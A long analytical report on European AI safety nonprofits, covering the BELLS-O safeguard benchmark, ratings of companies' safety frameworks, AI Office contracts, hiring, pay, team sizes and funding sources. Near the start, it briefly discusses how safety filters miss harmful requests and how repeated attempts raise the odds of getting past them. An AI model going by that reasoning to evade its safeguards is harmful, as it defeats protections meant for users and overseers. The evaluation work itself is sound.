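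The testers also found a flaw in their own test. A small model from the French company Mistral scored about 97%, which looked suspicious because another Mistral model had written some of the messages. After the testers had those messages paraphrased, its score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed.

The leading filter for plain requests had a false alarm rate of 0.0%, but the test contained only 300 harmless messages. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would flag none of the 300 about 5% of the time. On a service with a million harmless messages a day, that filter would raise 10,000 false alarms daily. Detection rates can also mislead. If a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and someone tries 20 times, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%, assuming the attempts are independent and the company doesn't close the account.

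BELLS-O covers three of the four risks that the Code makes compulsory. It omits loss of control because that risk doesn't apply to filters of this kind. It also doesn't test long conversations or AI agents, which were a large part of the original idea in 2024. It couldn't test filters that companies such as Anthropic build for their own models and don't offer separately, but the AI Office could examine those under its evaluation powers.

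### Rating the companies

SaferAI also rates AI companies' safety frameworks. Its July 2025 round used 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the principle and 100% if the company has implemented the principle in an exemplary way. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

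| Company | Score, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| Meta | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| xAI | 18% |

SaferAI rated none of the companies better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower than in the first round in October 2024. But small differences in score mean little. If all 65 criteria counted equally, the two-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI would amount to little more than one criterion.

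The larger limitation is that a framework describes what a company intends to do. A company could ignore an excellent framework, or manage risks well but describe its practices badly. The scores are also old. Anthropic has since replaced the framework that SaferAI rated, and the new one doesn't include the cyberattack category.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a newer and broader comparison. Anthropic again received the highest grade and led in five of six areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral, the leading European developer, came last. Both ratings place Anthropic at the top and xAI near the bottom, and because they use different methods, their agreement is some evidence for those placements.

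### Contracts with the AI Office and the British government

In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for technical assistance worth €9.08 million, divided into six lots. Five cover types of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from the way AI systems interact with society. Contractors on these lots hold workshops to build risk models, develop evaluations, write a standard procedure and reporting template for risk assessment, and keep monitoring the risk. The sixth lot is for software the Office can use to evaluate AI agents.

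SaferAI is part of the consortium that won Lot 1, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that does technical AI safety research, leads the consortium. SaferAI presumably contributes risk models and FAR.AI tests AI models, though the partners may well share both jobs. Lot 5, on sociotechnical risks, went to a group led by Technopolis, a policy consultancy, so the Office is also buying from outside the AI safety field.

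The average lot is worth about €1.5 million, shared among the members of a consortium. That would pay for many expert panels at $10,000 each, but panels can't replace missing evidence. SaferAI has tested its method most thoroughly on cybercrime, while Lot 1 covers the area where Anterola and colleagues could not justify a numerical estimate. The AI Office should probably ask first for a list of the unknowns and the tests that could resolve them, and only later for estimates of total harm.

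In October 2025, the British government gave SaferAI a much smaller contract, worth £63,542.92, to review the risk assessment methods of the government's AI Security Institute. The institute has far more technical staff than SaferAI, so it presumably wanted a second opinion rather than extra staff. The institute has also funded CeSIA's part of this work through a grant for BELLS-O.

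## Whom do they hire, and how do they choose?

SaferAI advertised for a research scientist to do its share of the AI Office contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The scientist would build the risk models, run workshops with AI Office staff, link benchmark scores to real-world risks, and brief the Office on new models and threats. In the advertisement, *Research Scientist*, SaferAI asks for a significant research background in AI "and/or" CBRN, and lists experience of risk modelling only as a bonus. Applicants could therefore include a toxicologist who has never trained a model or a machine-learning researcher who has never worked in a laboratory.

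Whichever of them gets the job will have to learn much of the other's subject while advising a regulator. These nonprofits seem to hire many of their technical staff this way, because very few people have both kinds of experience and AI companies offer those people several times the pay.

### What the adverts ask for

The table compares seven posts that the nonprofits advertised in 2025 and 2026. "Probably" marks a background inferred from the tasks.

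| Post | Main tasks | Background | Place and languages | Published pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, CBRN Research Scientist | Build risk models, brief the AI Office | Significant research in AI, CBRN or both | Paris or London preferred, remote possible; no French needed | $65,000–80,000 (up to $90,000 in the US) |
| SaferAI, Risk Modeling Lead | Set the research agenda for cyber, CBRN and loss-of-control risks | Probably senior research experience | Paris, London, San Francisco or remote | None |
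| SaferAI, Research Engineer | Help AI companies apply risk frameworks, run evaluations and red-teaming | Probably machine-learning engineering | Paris or London | None |
| SaferAI, Standards Researcher | Draft standards and argue for the wording | Probably technical or legal drafting | Paris, London or remote | None |
| Pour Demain Europe, policy track | Meet EU officials, write proposals | Professional experience in AI safety or governance, familiarity with the EU | Brussels; excellent English, with German or French a plus | None ("competitive") |
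| Pour Demain Europe, research track | Study evaluator access, standards and verification | The same, with hands-on technical work a plus | Flexible, with regular trips to Brussels; same languages | None ("competitive") |
| CeSIA, Head of Policy Analysis | Write analysis, brief ministries and parliaments, manage analysts | Management experience, ideally a record in AI policy or safety | Paris, or remote in the EU or UK; no French needed | €55,000–70,000 gross |

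The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Risk Modeling Lead* describes the tasks for that job, and its *Head of Policy Analysis* gives CeSIA's pay range. Effective altruism is a movement that encourages people to choose careers by how much good they can do. The board writes these summaries with AI, so small details may be wrong. The Research Engineer post appeared on another job board, AI Safety Careers.

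Pour Demain Europe has the same essential requirements for both tracks. For researchers, hands-on work with evaluations or standards is desirable but not essential. The Commission set a firmer minimum when it recruited technology specialists for the AI Office in 2024. Applicants needed a master's degree in computer science, engineering or another relevant field and at least a year in a technical job, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*.

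Pour Demain and CeSIA don't set a minimum number of years of experience, nor does SaferAI for its CBRN post. But in The Future Society's *AI Governance Roles, European Team* (2026), an analyst typically has up to two years of work experience, an associate two to five, and a senior associate more than five, including three or four in AI governance. Someone with four years in AI governance by August 2026 would have started before ChatGPT came out, so there can't be many such people.

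CeSIA's hiring in May 2026 was less technical than its plans. Its plans for the next 18 months included the "technical operationalisation of risk thresholds", which means turning a statement such as "no serious help with cyberattacks" into a test with a numerical limit. But it advertised for a head of policy analysis, a communications lead and an operations associate. CeSIA may already have enough engineers for the technical work, or it may plan to use the fellows and contract researchers whom the head of policy analysis would manage. If neither is true, it will have to delay its work on thresholds.

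SaferAI's hiring has shifted from policy to engineering. Before the French AI summit of February 2025, it was looking for a French speaker to build contacts with policymakers in France, according to SaferAI's *Head of Policy*. In 2026 it advertised several engineering posts, including two on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. *Research Scientist / Engineer* describes work on evaluations and threat models in Paris, London or San Francisco. *Founding Engineer, Infrastructure* covers the cloud systems that run such evaluations and the security of sensitive models and data. Both jobs involve working with AI developers, which would explain why San Francisco is one of the locations.

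### Who works there now

SaferAI's senior staff mostly learned their trades outside AI. Malcolm Murray, the head of research, worked at the advisory firm Gartner from 2015 to 2023, where he rose to managing vice-president and oversaw work on risk and audit. He then spent a year as an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, and joined SaferAI in September 2024, according to The Org's *Malcolm Murray*. He has been a "superforecaster" since 2014, a title the company Good Judgment gives to people with unusually good prediction records. That experience is useful in his current job, which requires him to get probability estimates from reluctant experts.

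James Gealy, who leads the standards work, was an engineer in the aviation industry. Chloé Touzet, the head of policy, spent five years as a researcher at the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, and has a PhD in political economy from Oxford, according to RUSI's *Chloe Touzet*. Her earlier policy work was on labour. Henry Papadatos has a master's degree in robotics and data science and did technical research on language models before he joined.

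All four still appear to work there. Profiles from autumn 2025 to spring 2026 list Murray, Gealy and Touzet in the same jobs. Papadatos seems to have been promoted, since a notice for early 2026 from Arcadia Impact, which runs research programmes on AI governance, lists him as executive director. Only Siméon Campos, the founder, has left daily management.

Adam Gleave, who awarded SaferAI a grant through Manifund in about 2025, liked the team's range of experience but wrote that many members, including Campos, were junior and that the experienced ones mostly came from parallel fields. That is a fair description, but hiring from parallel fields makes sense if the aim is to make AI companies handle risk as aircraft makers do. SaferAI had a greater shortage of machine-learning researchers than of senior staff. It planned to use new funding to hire some researchers to work with Murray, and it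 seems to be still looking, judging by its recent job adverts.

CeSIA's founders had backgrounds closer to AI. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie did research at two French institutes, was chief technology officer of a start-up, and was a teaching assistant on technical courses in London and Berkeley, according to his website. Alexandre Variengien, the first head of research, had worked in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. He was second author of a well-known paper that identified the parts of a small language model responsible for picking the right name to finish a sentence, such as "Anna" after "Anna and Tom went to a shop, and Tom handed a bag to".

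It is less clear whether Variengien is still there. He had the same title in mid-2025, according to his OECD profile, but he didn't co-write the BELLS papers from 2025 and 2026. Other people have evidently taken over much of the testing, though he may still supervise it.

CeSIA wrote on its 2024 Manifund page that it was hard to find policy staff with both deep knowledge of the subject and good contacts. Charles Martinet, now its head of policy, comes close to having both. He worked at the French economy ministry and in the European Parliament's administration, had a summer fellowship at GovAI, and took part in the Code of Practice process as an independent expert, according to the OECD's profile *Charles Martinet*. His degree is in governance and diplomacy. He also coordinates research on international governance at an Oxford University institute, so he may not work for CeSIA full-time.

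### What each kind of specialist brings

In the earlier hospital example, the model broke into 40 of 100 practice networks, below the threshold of 50. A nonprofit gives the company's report to four new employees with different backgrounds.

A machine-learning engineer would start by checking how the company counted refusals in its test, which tools the model had, and how many attempts it got. With access to the model, she could repeat the test herself. She probably doesn't know which article of the AI Act applies, but she can read the relevant ones in a day or two. It will take her much longer to learn who in Brussels makes the decision and what kind of evidence that person can use. If she joins a standards committee, she will also have to accept wording she considers second best.

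A risk specialist from another industry would question the threshold. If criminals already break into hospital networks easily but then fail to disable the backups, a test of break-ins measures the wrong step. Someone like Murray can see this without writing any code. But engineers in older industries are used to parts with known failure rates, and they have to adjust to a product that its maker replaces every few months and whose uses nobody can list in advance.

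A standards or audit specialist would ask whether a second team, following the written instructions, would get the same score. He can turn a vague duty into a requirement that an auditor can check, and he knows how to take it through a committee. He has to learn enough about language models to choose the right thing to measure. A clause that requires 1,000 test questions is precise but useless if the model saw all 1,000 during training. (Gealy came to this work from engineering, so the committee skills can be learned too.)

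A policy analyst with technical fluency would know that the AI Office can request the missing details under Article 91, and which official to tell. She is fluent enough to notice the 25 refusals and ask why they count as failures. She doesn't have to program, but until she has more experience she will need an engineer to tell her whether the company's answer is adequate. CeSIA's Head of Policy Analysis role and Pour Demain's policy track suit this kind of person.

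The policy analyst is probably the easiest of the four to hire at nonprofit salaries, and the engineer the hardest. Analysts can learn to read test reports on the job, but they can't learn to build a secure test environment just by attending meetings about it.

The European Commission's 2026 call for AI Office staff has separate profiles for machine learning, security, audit and compliance, and particular risk areas such as CBRN. Pour Demain, by contrast, looks for one researcher to cover evaluator access, standards, incident reporting and verification.

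### How they choose

SaferAI begins with a screening call. Candidates who pass it do a paid work test and discuss their approach in an interview. The last stage is a three-day paid trial working with the team. When the group recruited a research programme manager in June 2026, it added an interview before the work test and more interviews after it, according to Opportunities for Youth's *SaferAI Research Program Manager Position 2026* (2026). A chief operating officer runs the process and handles references, according to SaferAI's *Chief Operating Officer (COO)*.

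A good work test for a risk modeller might be to split a phishing attack into steps, find a baseline for one of them, and explain how wrong that number could be. A language model can now write a decent answer to such a test, so the interview afterwards matters more than it used to. There, candidates have to explain for themselves why they trusted one crime survey over another.

The three-day trial is harder for people with full-time jobs, who have to take leave for it. Some contracts also forbid paid work for anyone else. Freelancers and recent graduates can accept more easily than a risk manager at a bank, although SaferAI could probably use more people with that background. But the trial also lets candidates see how the team works before they give up a permanent job.

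The first stage of applying for Pour Demain Europe's adviser post takes five to ten minutes. Applicants state how many years they have worked in several areas, name their most relevant job, and rate their language skills. They also name two or three thinkers who have influenced their views on AI. They say how they would give away $1 million to strengthen AI governance, naming two organisations other than Pour Demain and the work they would fund.

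The grant question on Pour Demain's application form quickly shows who knows the field. Someone who has followed the debate for a year can answer it in two minutes, but a nuclear safety engineer who might be the better researcher probably can't. Applicants can also mention who recommended them, which gives another small advantage to people with connections. The form has no technical exercise, so any test of technical ability has to come later.

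The Future Society starts with a work test and holds interviews afterwards. This gives unknown applicants a better chance, but it takes up the time of many people who won't get the job. Applicants may use AI tools if they disclose it. In one essay question, they must assume that the final goal is an international agency that can prohibit unsafe AI training, and explain how the EU could contribute. An applicant who doubts such an agency is a good idea can still write a strong answer, but may wonder whether The Future Society is the right employer.

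The Commission's process for the AI Office is more bureaucratic. Candidates register in a central database, which officials search for the best matches when a post becomes vacant. They may invite those candidates to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Passing the test does not guarantee a job. The published procedure does not require candidates to show any work, which seems odd for posts that involve building evaluations.

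### Languages, visas and travel

French matters less than one might expect from where these groups are based. SaferAI required it for its first head of policy but not for the CBRN scientist or the chief operating officer. CeSIA requires it for communications and operations but not for policy analysis, even though that job includes briefings at ministries and hearings in parliament. A French-speaking colleague presumably handles some of these.

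Needing a visa is a bigger obstacle. Neither Pour Demain nor The Future Society can sponsor one, so applicants must already have the right to work where they will live. SaferAI considers remote candidates from anywhere, which makes it the most realistic choice for an Indian or American engineer who doesn't want to move. Neither could join the AI Office, which recruits only EU citizens who know two official EU languages.

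Remote jobs have conditions too. Pour Demain's researcher has to travel to Brussels regularly, and The Future Society's remote staff must be available for calls between 4 pm and 6 pm UTC, which in Brussels is 5 pm to 7 pm in winter and 6 pm to 8 pm in summer.

### Pay

Few of these employers publish salaries. SaferAI offers the CBRN scientist $65,000 to $80,000 outside the US, or about €60,000–74,000 at the exchange rate implied by The Future Society's figures. CeSIA offers its head of policy analysis slightly less. The Future Society pays analysts in Europe €53,900, associates €69,500 and senior associates €91,500, and doesn't negotiate. Pour Demain promises its advisers only a competitive salary, but Pour Demain Europe was willing to consider matching or exceeding a managing director's past pay, even above its normal scale.

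AI companies pay far more for similar work. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment* lists a salary of $174,000 to $253,000 for a job at Google DeepMind measuring risks from advanced models. The range may apply only to the American offices, but its minimum is more than double SaferAI's maximum outside the US. Some American nonprofits also pay much more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California offered $120,000 to $200,000 for a technical governance researcher, according to AI Safety Careers, while SaferAI offered at most $90,000 for someone in the US.

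Pay varies a lot among British groups. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *AI Policy Manager / Senior AI Policy Manager* lists a salary range of £65,388 to £93,723. RAND Europe's pay for analysts of advanced AI policy started at £30,000, or £40,000 for senior analysts, according to IT Jobs Watch's *Senior Research Analyst/Research Analyst (Frontier AI policy)*.

Pay at the AI Office is harder to compare, because EU staff pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax. Basic pay in the specialists' contract group started at €4,449 a month in 2026, or about €53,000 a year, according to EU Jobs Aggregator's *Senior Agent*. That looks like less than SaferAI or CeSIA offers, but it excludes allowances. In the 2024 call, a specialist with two years of experience who moved to Belgium with a partner and no children would take home about €4,180 a month, or €50,000 a year. With more than five years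 of experience and two small children, the figure was €6,170 a month.

A single person in France keeps roughly two-thirds of a gross salary between €55,000 and €70,000, so CeSIA's head of policy analysis would take home at most about €47,000. A fairly junior specialist at the AI Office who had moved from abroad would take home more, though one already living in Brussels would receive smaller allowances. The AI Office's pay therefore puts it at a disadvantage when competing for staff with Google, but not with most of these nonprofits. If the Office loses candidates to them, the likelier reasons are its slow procedures or the candidates' wish to criticise policy in public, which officials mostly can't do.

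### Ways in

ML4Good, the bootcamp programme that Segerie founded, is the most common technical starting point with a direct link to CeSIA. CeSIA says the programme trains about 250 people a year. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, lists a grant of $140,382 to the programme on its page *ML4Good*. There is little public data on where graduates end up. The closest figure comes from CeSIA's founders, who wrote in 2024 that their teaching in France had reached more than 1,000 students in two years and directed more than 30 towards careers in AI safety.

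Thirty out of 1,000 is about 3%, which isn't bad if most of the 1,000 only attended a talk or a short course. But the founders counted the careers themselves, and some of those 30 people would have gone into the field anyway. A bootcamp can teach a mathematics graduate what an evaluation is, but it is unlikely to be enough preparation for a job like SaferAI's Risk Modeling Lead.

The Talos Fellowship is the main route into policy roles. Fellows take an eight-week online course, spend a week in Brussels meeting people who work on AI policy, and can then do a paid placement of four to six months. Hosts have included The Future Society, the Centre for Future Generations and the OECD's AI observatory, according to Talos Network. An earlier version, the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, had the same three parts, and the Talos Institute planned to run it twice a year from 2024.

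Applicants to the Talos fellowship write short essays, then complete a test of about 90 minutes and an automated interview of about half an hour. They then have a live interview, and sometimes another with the host organisation. Talos strongly prefers EU citizens because many of the most important jobs in EU institutions are closed to everyone else. Applications for the spring 2026 group closed in October 2025 and placements could last until October 2026, so it can take a year from the application deadline to the end of a placement.

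A fellowship placement gives a think tank a much longer work trial than SaferAI's three days. Zoe Tzifa-Kratira joined the Centre for Future Generations as a Talos fellow and worked on turning technical safety research into policy recommendations. That work was part of the centre's advanced AI programme, which has since moved to Arq, so Arq may have inherited this source of recruits along with the team.

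*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reviewed more than 600 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes, including Talos and GovAI. Over 10% had gone on to another fellowship, which the author considered inefficient. That may be right if people take further fellowships because there aren't enough jobs. But a programmer who does a technical fellowship and then a policy one gains the combination of skills that SaferAI and Pour Demain have trouble finding. The 10% figure doesn't separate these cases, and it covers programmes around the world.

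Mid-career people have fewer routes, because a six-month placement at trainee pay is hard to accept for someone with a mortgage. Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce places experienced professionals who want to apply what they know to advanced AI in small research teams for 12 weeks, guided by an expert. Papadatos supervised a project for early 2026 on how well a company's argument that its model will stay under control withstands criticism. Over the 12 weeks, a risk manager from a bank could show him skills that a three-day trial might miss.

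### Where people go afterwards

More is known about where these people came from than about where they go next. Most documented moves are within the same small field. Max Reddel and several colleagues went from the Centre for Future Generations to Arq when the programme moved, and Murray and Martinet both spent time at GovAI before their current jobs.

The Scientific Panel is the clearest route into an official role. Its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society. Members must be independent of AI providers, so a nonprofit researcher can qualify more easily than an engineer at Google, although paid advice to AI companies could raise questions about the researcher's independence. Membership is a part-time advisory role, so an expert can join without leaving a nonprofit.

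There is little public evidence of technical staff leaving SaferAI, CeSIA or Pour Demain for the AI Office or an AI company. Such moves may still happen, since the groups are young and the Office doesn't publish its engineers' former employers. AI companies can easily find recruits at SaferAI, where several engineering posts involve working with them directly, and they can offer an engineer more than twice the salary.

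The roughly 40 AI Office posts planned for 2027 could change this. The Commission is looking for people who know model evaluation, CBRN risks, audits and forecasting, areas that closely match the work of SaferAI's staff. Under the posts' conflict-of-interest rules, a scientist who had built CBRN models for the Office under SaferAI's contract might have to stay out of decisions about that contract, but she would be one of the few applicants who already knew how the Office uses a risk model.

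## How small are the teams, and what follows from that?

CeSIA had seven people in early 2026, according to Segerie's CV, and perhaps a third of its work is technical. If the AI Office hired two of its engineers, CeSIA might have no technical staff left. Pour Demain Europe is even smaller. Together, these nonprofits probably employ fewer technical people than the AI Office's safety unit does.

### How many people work there

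The technical column in this table is a rough estimate, based on job titles and the kind of work each group does.

| Organisation | Date | All staff | Technical AI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CeSIA | 2024 (plan) | 6 full-time equivalents | 1 or 2 |
| CeSIA | Late 2024 | 8 employees, 3 freelancers | 2 to 4 |
| CeSIA | Early 2026 | 7 | About 2 |
| SaferAI | Autumn 2025 | At least 6 | At least 3 |
| Pour Demain Europe | August 2026 | 5 | 1 or 2 |
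| Centre for Future Generations | 2025 | 35 full-time equivalents, all programmes | 1 to 3 |

The number for SaferAI understates its size. SaferAI's *Chief Operating Officer*, a job advertisement with a deadline of 31 October 2025, describes an executive director with five direct reports, some of whom lead teams of their own.

Most of the 35 posts at the Centre for Future Generations were probably outside AI, since its AI team page named only eight people before the move to Arq. One of the eight was a senior fellow, who may have been part-time, and only Daan Juijn's title sounded technical. The page didn't list everyone who ever worked on AI there. It left out Zoe Tzifa-Kratira, who has a master's degree in AI focused on machine learning, according to the centre's *Zoe Tzifa-Kratira*.

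CeSIA's staff numbers barely changed between late 2024 and early 2026. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the British research group GovAI expanded its research team from 11 to 17 in 2025, an increase almost as large as CeSIA's entire staff.

### What a post costs

CeSIA budgeted $212,000 for salaries in its first year, $74,000 for programmes such as research grants and workshops, and $52,000 for general costs, according to its Manifund page. The salaries were for six full-time equivalents (five full-time staff and two part-time), or about $35,000 each. That seems very low for Paris, even for a start-up, because it has to cover the employer's social charges as well as the salary.

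CeSIA labelled the $212,000 as salaries for all six posts, but it probably covers only the 3.5 that were still unfunded, or about $60,600 each. CeSIA had already raised $150,000 and marked 2.5 posts as funded (the heads of research and policy and half of the executive director's post), which works out to $60,000 each. Because the two figures are so close, the real cost per post is probably about $60,000.

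The Centre for Future Generations spent €3.9 million on personnel in 2025, an average of about €111,000 across 35 posts. That is about twice CeSIA's cost per post (roughly €55,000 at 2024 exchange rates).

The Centre's figure may be too high, because the €3.9 million includes contractors' fees and staff whom another company formally employs on the Centre's behalf, and the 35 posts may not include all of these people. If the money paid for 42 people, the cost would be €93,000 per person. The Centre's average also covers a chief executive and other senior managers across all its subjects. CeSIA's figure, by contrast, was a plan by founders who may have been willing to accept low pay for a year.

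Some work doesn't appear in personnel costs. When Adam Gleave assessed SaferAI for Manifund, its founder, Siméon Campos, was running the organisation without a salary and living on other grants. SaferAI wanted to put him on the payroll, which would have raised its costs without adding anyone to the team.

Low costs also mean a small grant matters a lot. A funding cut of $120,000 a year would eliminate two of CeSIA's seven posts at its 2024 rates, but only about one of 35 at the Centre for Future Generations.

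### Should such a small team do so many things?

Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asked on CeSIA's Manifund page in 2024 why the small, new organisation had chosen to attempt advocacy, technical research and training at once. These seemed to him very different things, and he asked how concerned CeSIA was about being spread too thin.

One problem for small teams is that overhead takes up a larger share of their time. Each line of work requires someone to follow the news, keep up contacts and answer emails before it produces anything. If this took a quarter of one person's time (an invented figure), four lines of work would use up a whole post, which is a seventh of CeSIA's staff but a thirty-fifth of the Centre for Future Generations'.

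Florent Berthet, CeSIA's head of operations, was also running its parent organisation, EffiSciences, at the time. He replied that CeSIA might eventually have to narrow its work, but that trying several approaches would show which were worth keeping. He thought the approaches also supported each other, because training brought in volunteers and technical projects gave CeSIA a reason to talk to public institutions. He added that the BELLS project on safeguards needed few people, and that CeSIA could restrict it to a few benchmarks if money or staff ran short.

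Trying many things is a sensible way to start an organisation, provided that it later drops some of them. By late 2024, CeSIA didn't seem to have dropped much. In about six months, its staff had run round tables with regulators and companies, worked with nine YouTubers and explored whether programmers could write advanced AI as ordinary, readable code, in addition to BELLS, the Code of Practice and the teaching. They were also holding about one small event a week. CeSIA said that this was a lot of different activities and that it might narrow its focus.

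CeSIA has done so in part. Its training programme, ML4Good, was moving to a separate organisation with its own director. By 2026, CeSIA had three tracks, covering France, the EU and international red lines. None was for training, although Segerie still teaches and works on the textbook. Berthet had said the BELLS project might shrink, and its latest version leaves out AI agents.

But CeSIA has also added a global campaign and a contract with the AI Office, with about the same number of people. Berthet could fairly answer that this growth came from successful experiments. The red lines campaign grew out of an opinion piece and a panel discussion in Paris, two of the many things CeSIA tried in 2024. The drawback is that the same executive director now leads the campaign, the organisation and part of the contract work.

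Gleave was mainly concerned about SaferAI's management. He wrote in about 2025 that the group had grown quickly since 2023 under inexperienced leaders, and that its standards work, company ratings and policy advice complemented each other but would need coordinating. He also pointed out that SaferAI had the right skills, but in different people. A standard for testing cyber risks, for instance, needs someone who understands committees, someone who can estimate probabilities and someone who can run the test, and employing all three won't help much unless they talk often.

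Gleave recommended funding SaferAI anyway, and noted that it intended to explore a more focused approach over the next six months. SaferAI then seems to have focused more on improving its management than on narrowing its programme. It advertised for a chief operating officer who would cut the director's direct reports from five to three within six months, and introduce performance reviews, individual goals and better project management. These are reasonable responses to Gleave's concern about management.

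The new post was very broad, however, covering management, fundraising, hiring, strategy and the review of research papers. It required only two years of relevant leadership or operations experience. SaferAI also planned to open a London office. It has since taken on work for the AI Office and the British government, while continuing to work on standards and advise AI companies. If it dropped any work, it was probably the ratings, since the latest round appears to be from July 2025.

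### How they extend their reach

A small group can take on a large contract by sharing it. CeSIA is evaluating harmful manipulation from 2026 to 2028 in a consortium with Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp. Segerie describes CeSIA's focus as risk modelling, and the partners can presumably supply engineers that CeSIA doesn't have. But if they deliver test results late, CeSIA's risk models will be late too. The AI Office also decides what the consortium has to produce.

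Such a contract can also change what a small organisation works on. If this lot is worth the tender's average of about €1.5 million and the partners split it equally, CeSIA would get about €380,000, enough to employ three people for two years at its 2024 costs. Nearly half the team would be working on tasks specified by the AI Office.

Co-writing papers is a lighter arrangement. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) examines how artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, could affect Europe. Four of its 11 authors also appear on the Centre for Future Generations' AI team page, where they make up half of the small team. They gained seven co-authors for the report but had to agree on a text with them.

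Larger projects can't always wait for everyone to agree. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) has contributors from several organisations, who took part in a personal capacity. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center was the editorial lead and was responsible for resolving disagreements about the content. Monika Schnitzer, an economist at LMU Munich, convened the senior experts, who included the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion. KIRA could hardly have employed people this senior. But being listed as a contributor doesn't imply endorsement of the whole strategy, and contributors who lost an argument are still listed, so an official can't tell from the list who supports a particular recommendation.

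Part-time advisers are a cheap source of experience. Cornelia Kutterer, formerly Microsoft's senior director of EU government affairs, has advised SaferAI, which probably could not have afforded her full-time. CeSIA planned to have Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, as its part-time scientific director. Such advisers can spot a bad idea quickly, but their other jobs may leave them too busy to help with a two-week consultation, for example if it falls during exams.

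CeSIA has relied more on volunteers than the other groups seem to. Berthet counted more than 15 volunteers in 2024, and public outreach was staffed by about half a paid post plus three or four volunteers. In its late 2024 announcement, CeSIA named 22 outside collaborators, twice its number of employees and freelancers. They included Diego Dorn, the main contributor to BELLS, and Alexandre Variengien, whom CeSIA had earlier presented as head of research. BELLS, CeSIA's best-known technical project, depended heavily on people outside the core team, who could leave whenever they found a full-time job elsewhere.

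BELLS continued anyway, although each of its three main papers has a different first author. Dorn and Segerie stayed on for the second paper, and Mariaccia, who led the second, stayed on for the third. With so few people, one more departure at the wrong time could have left the next paper with no one from the previous team.

### What this means for an employee

New staff get a lot of responsibility quickly. In late 2024, Pour Demain advertised for a co-lead on EU AI policy to work closely with its one existing lead. Pour Demain's *Advocate for safe Artificial Intelligence in the EU* lists duties from researching and writing policy briefs to meeting politicians and handling publicity, on subjects from enforcement of the AI Act to technical standards. The job could be four days a week and was due to start between January and March 2025. By then the chairs of the Code of Practice had already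 published two drafts, so the existing lead had to manage that period without the new colleague.

SaferAI told applicants that any colleague could significantly shape the organisation, which is probably true in a team this small. Someone who likes variety might enjoy such a team, but an engineer who wants to specialise would have a harder time, because she would often have to switch to other work.

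SaferAI's CBRN scientist would have few colleagues to learn from. According to the job advert, she has to coordinate biosecurity, chemical, radiological and nuclear experts. Those experts may be excellent, but they won't be working beside her when she has to decide whether a probability should be 2% or 20%. GovAI, by contrast, has 17 researchers and separate teams for risk management and threat modelling. Its threat modelling team continued after changing leaders within its first year.

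SaferAI's standards work might not survive a departure so easily. James Gealy holds both leading roles that the AI Standards Hub lists for SaferAI, one European and one international. If he left, the committees would continue and the European project would still have its other leader, but SaferAI would lose two positions that took years to earn. It couldn't simply hand them to a replacement, because experts sit on these committees through national standards bodies. The Standards Researcher it has advertised for would be the obvious successor, but would first need to spend enough time in the meetings to gain the other experts' trust.

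A larger organisation doesn't always offer staff more stability. The Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025), which the board approved in November 2025, listed advanced AI as a programme for 2026, centred on a CERN for AI. Within months, the board decided to move that portfolio to Arq. Someone who joined the AI team at the end of 2025 for the stability of a 35-person organisation could have been working for a start-up by summer 2026. The Centre also got a new head of finance and operations in March 2026 and a chief impact officer in June, after its chief programme officer left in May.

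## Who pays for them, and how much of the money is American?

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, appears more often than any other donor in these nonprofits' public grant records. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which an American company runs for him. If his money counts as American for that reason, all the money in SaferAI's grants with published amounts is American; otherwise, only about a fifth of it is.

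The funding records are also incomplete. SaferAI keeps most of its funders' names private, CeSIA has named its main funders but not the amounts they gave, and the Centre for Future Generations publishes its total income but not how much each donor gave.

### What counts as American money?

Calling a European nonprofit "American-funded" could mean that the donor lives in the US, that the foundation is based there, or that the donor made the fortune there. The last test is too broad to be useful, because almost every large technology fortune has some American connection. Tallinn helped build Skype in Europe, but American companies later bought it, and he has since invested in AI companies including Anthropic. Steven Schuurman, the Dutch co-founder of the Centre for Future Generations, also co-founded Elastic, a software company that started in Amsterdam and listed its shares in New York.

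This report counts money as American if the donor lives in the US or, for a pooled fund, if most of the money comes from donors who live there. The donor's home is the best test because the donor is the one who can stop paying. Jaan Tallinn's grants count as Estonian because he lives in Estonia.

The main objection to this rule is that other people do much of the choosing. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve part-time evaluators, several of whom work in the US, estimated how much good a grant to each applicant would do and how quickly the benefit would shrink as the grant grew. Tallinn set how far he would defer to each evaluator, software used these settings and the estimates to produce a list of grants, and he could make some final adjustments to the amounts. An American evaluator can therefore have more influence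 on a particular grant than Tallinn does, so the table below marks his grants as "American-run".

In 2026, Dustin Moskovitz, the American co-founder of Facebook, joined Tallinn as the fund's second donor and is paying $29.03 million of that year's main round, against Tallinn's $34.10 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). About 46% of the round is therefore American money. Anyone classifying a grant from it has to check which of the two men paid, because the fund's name no longer shows this.

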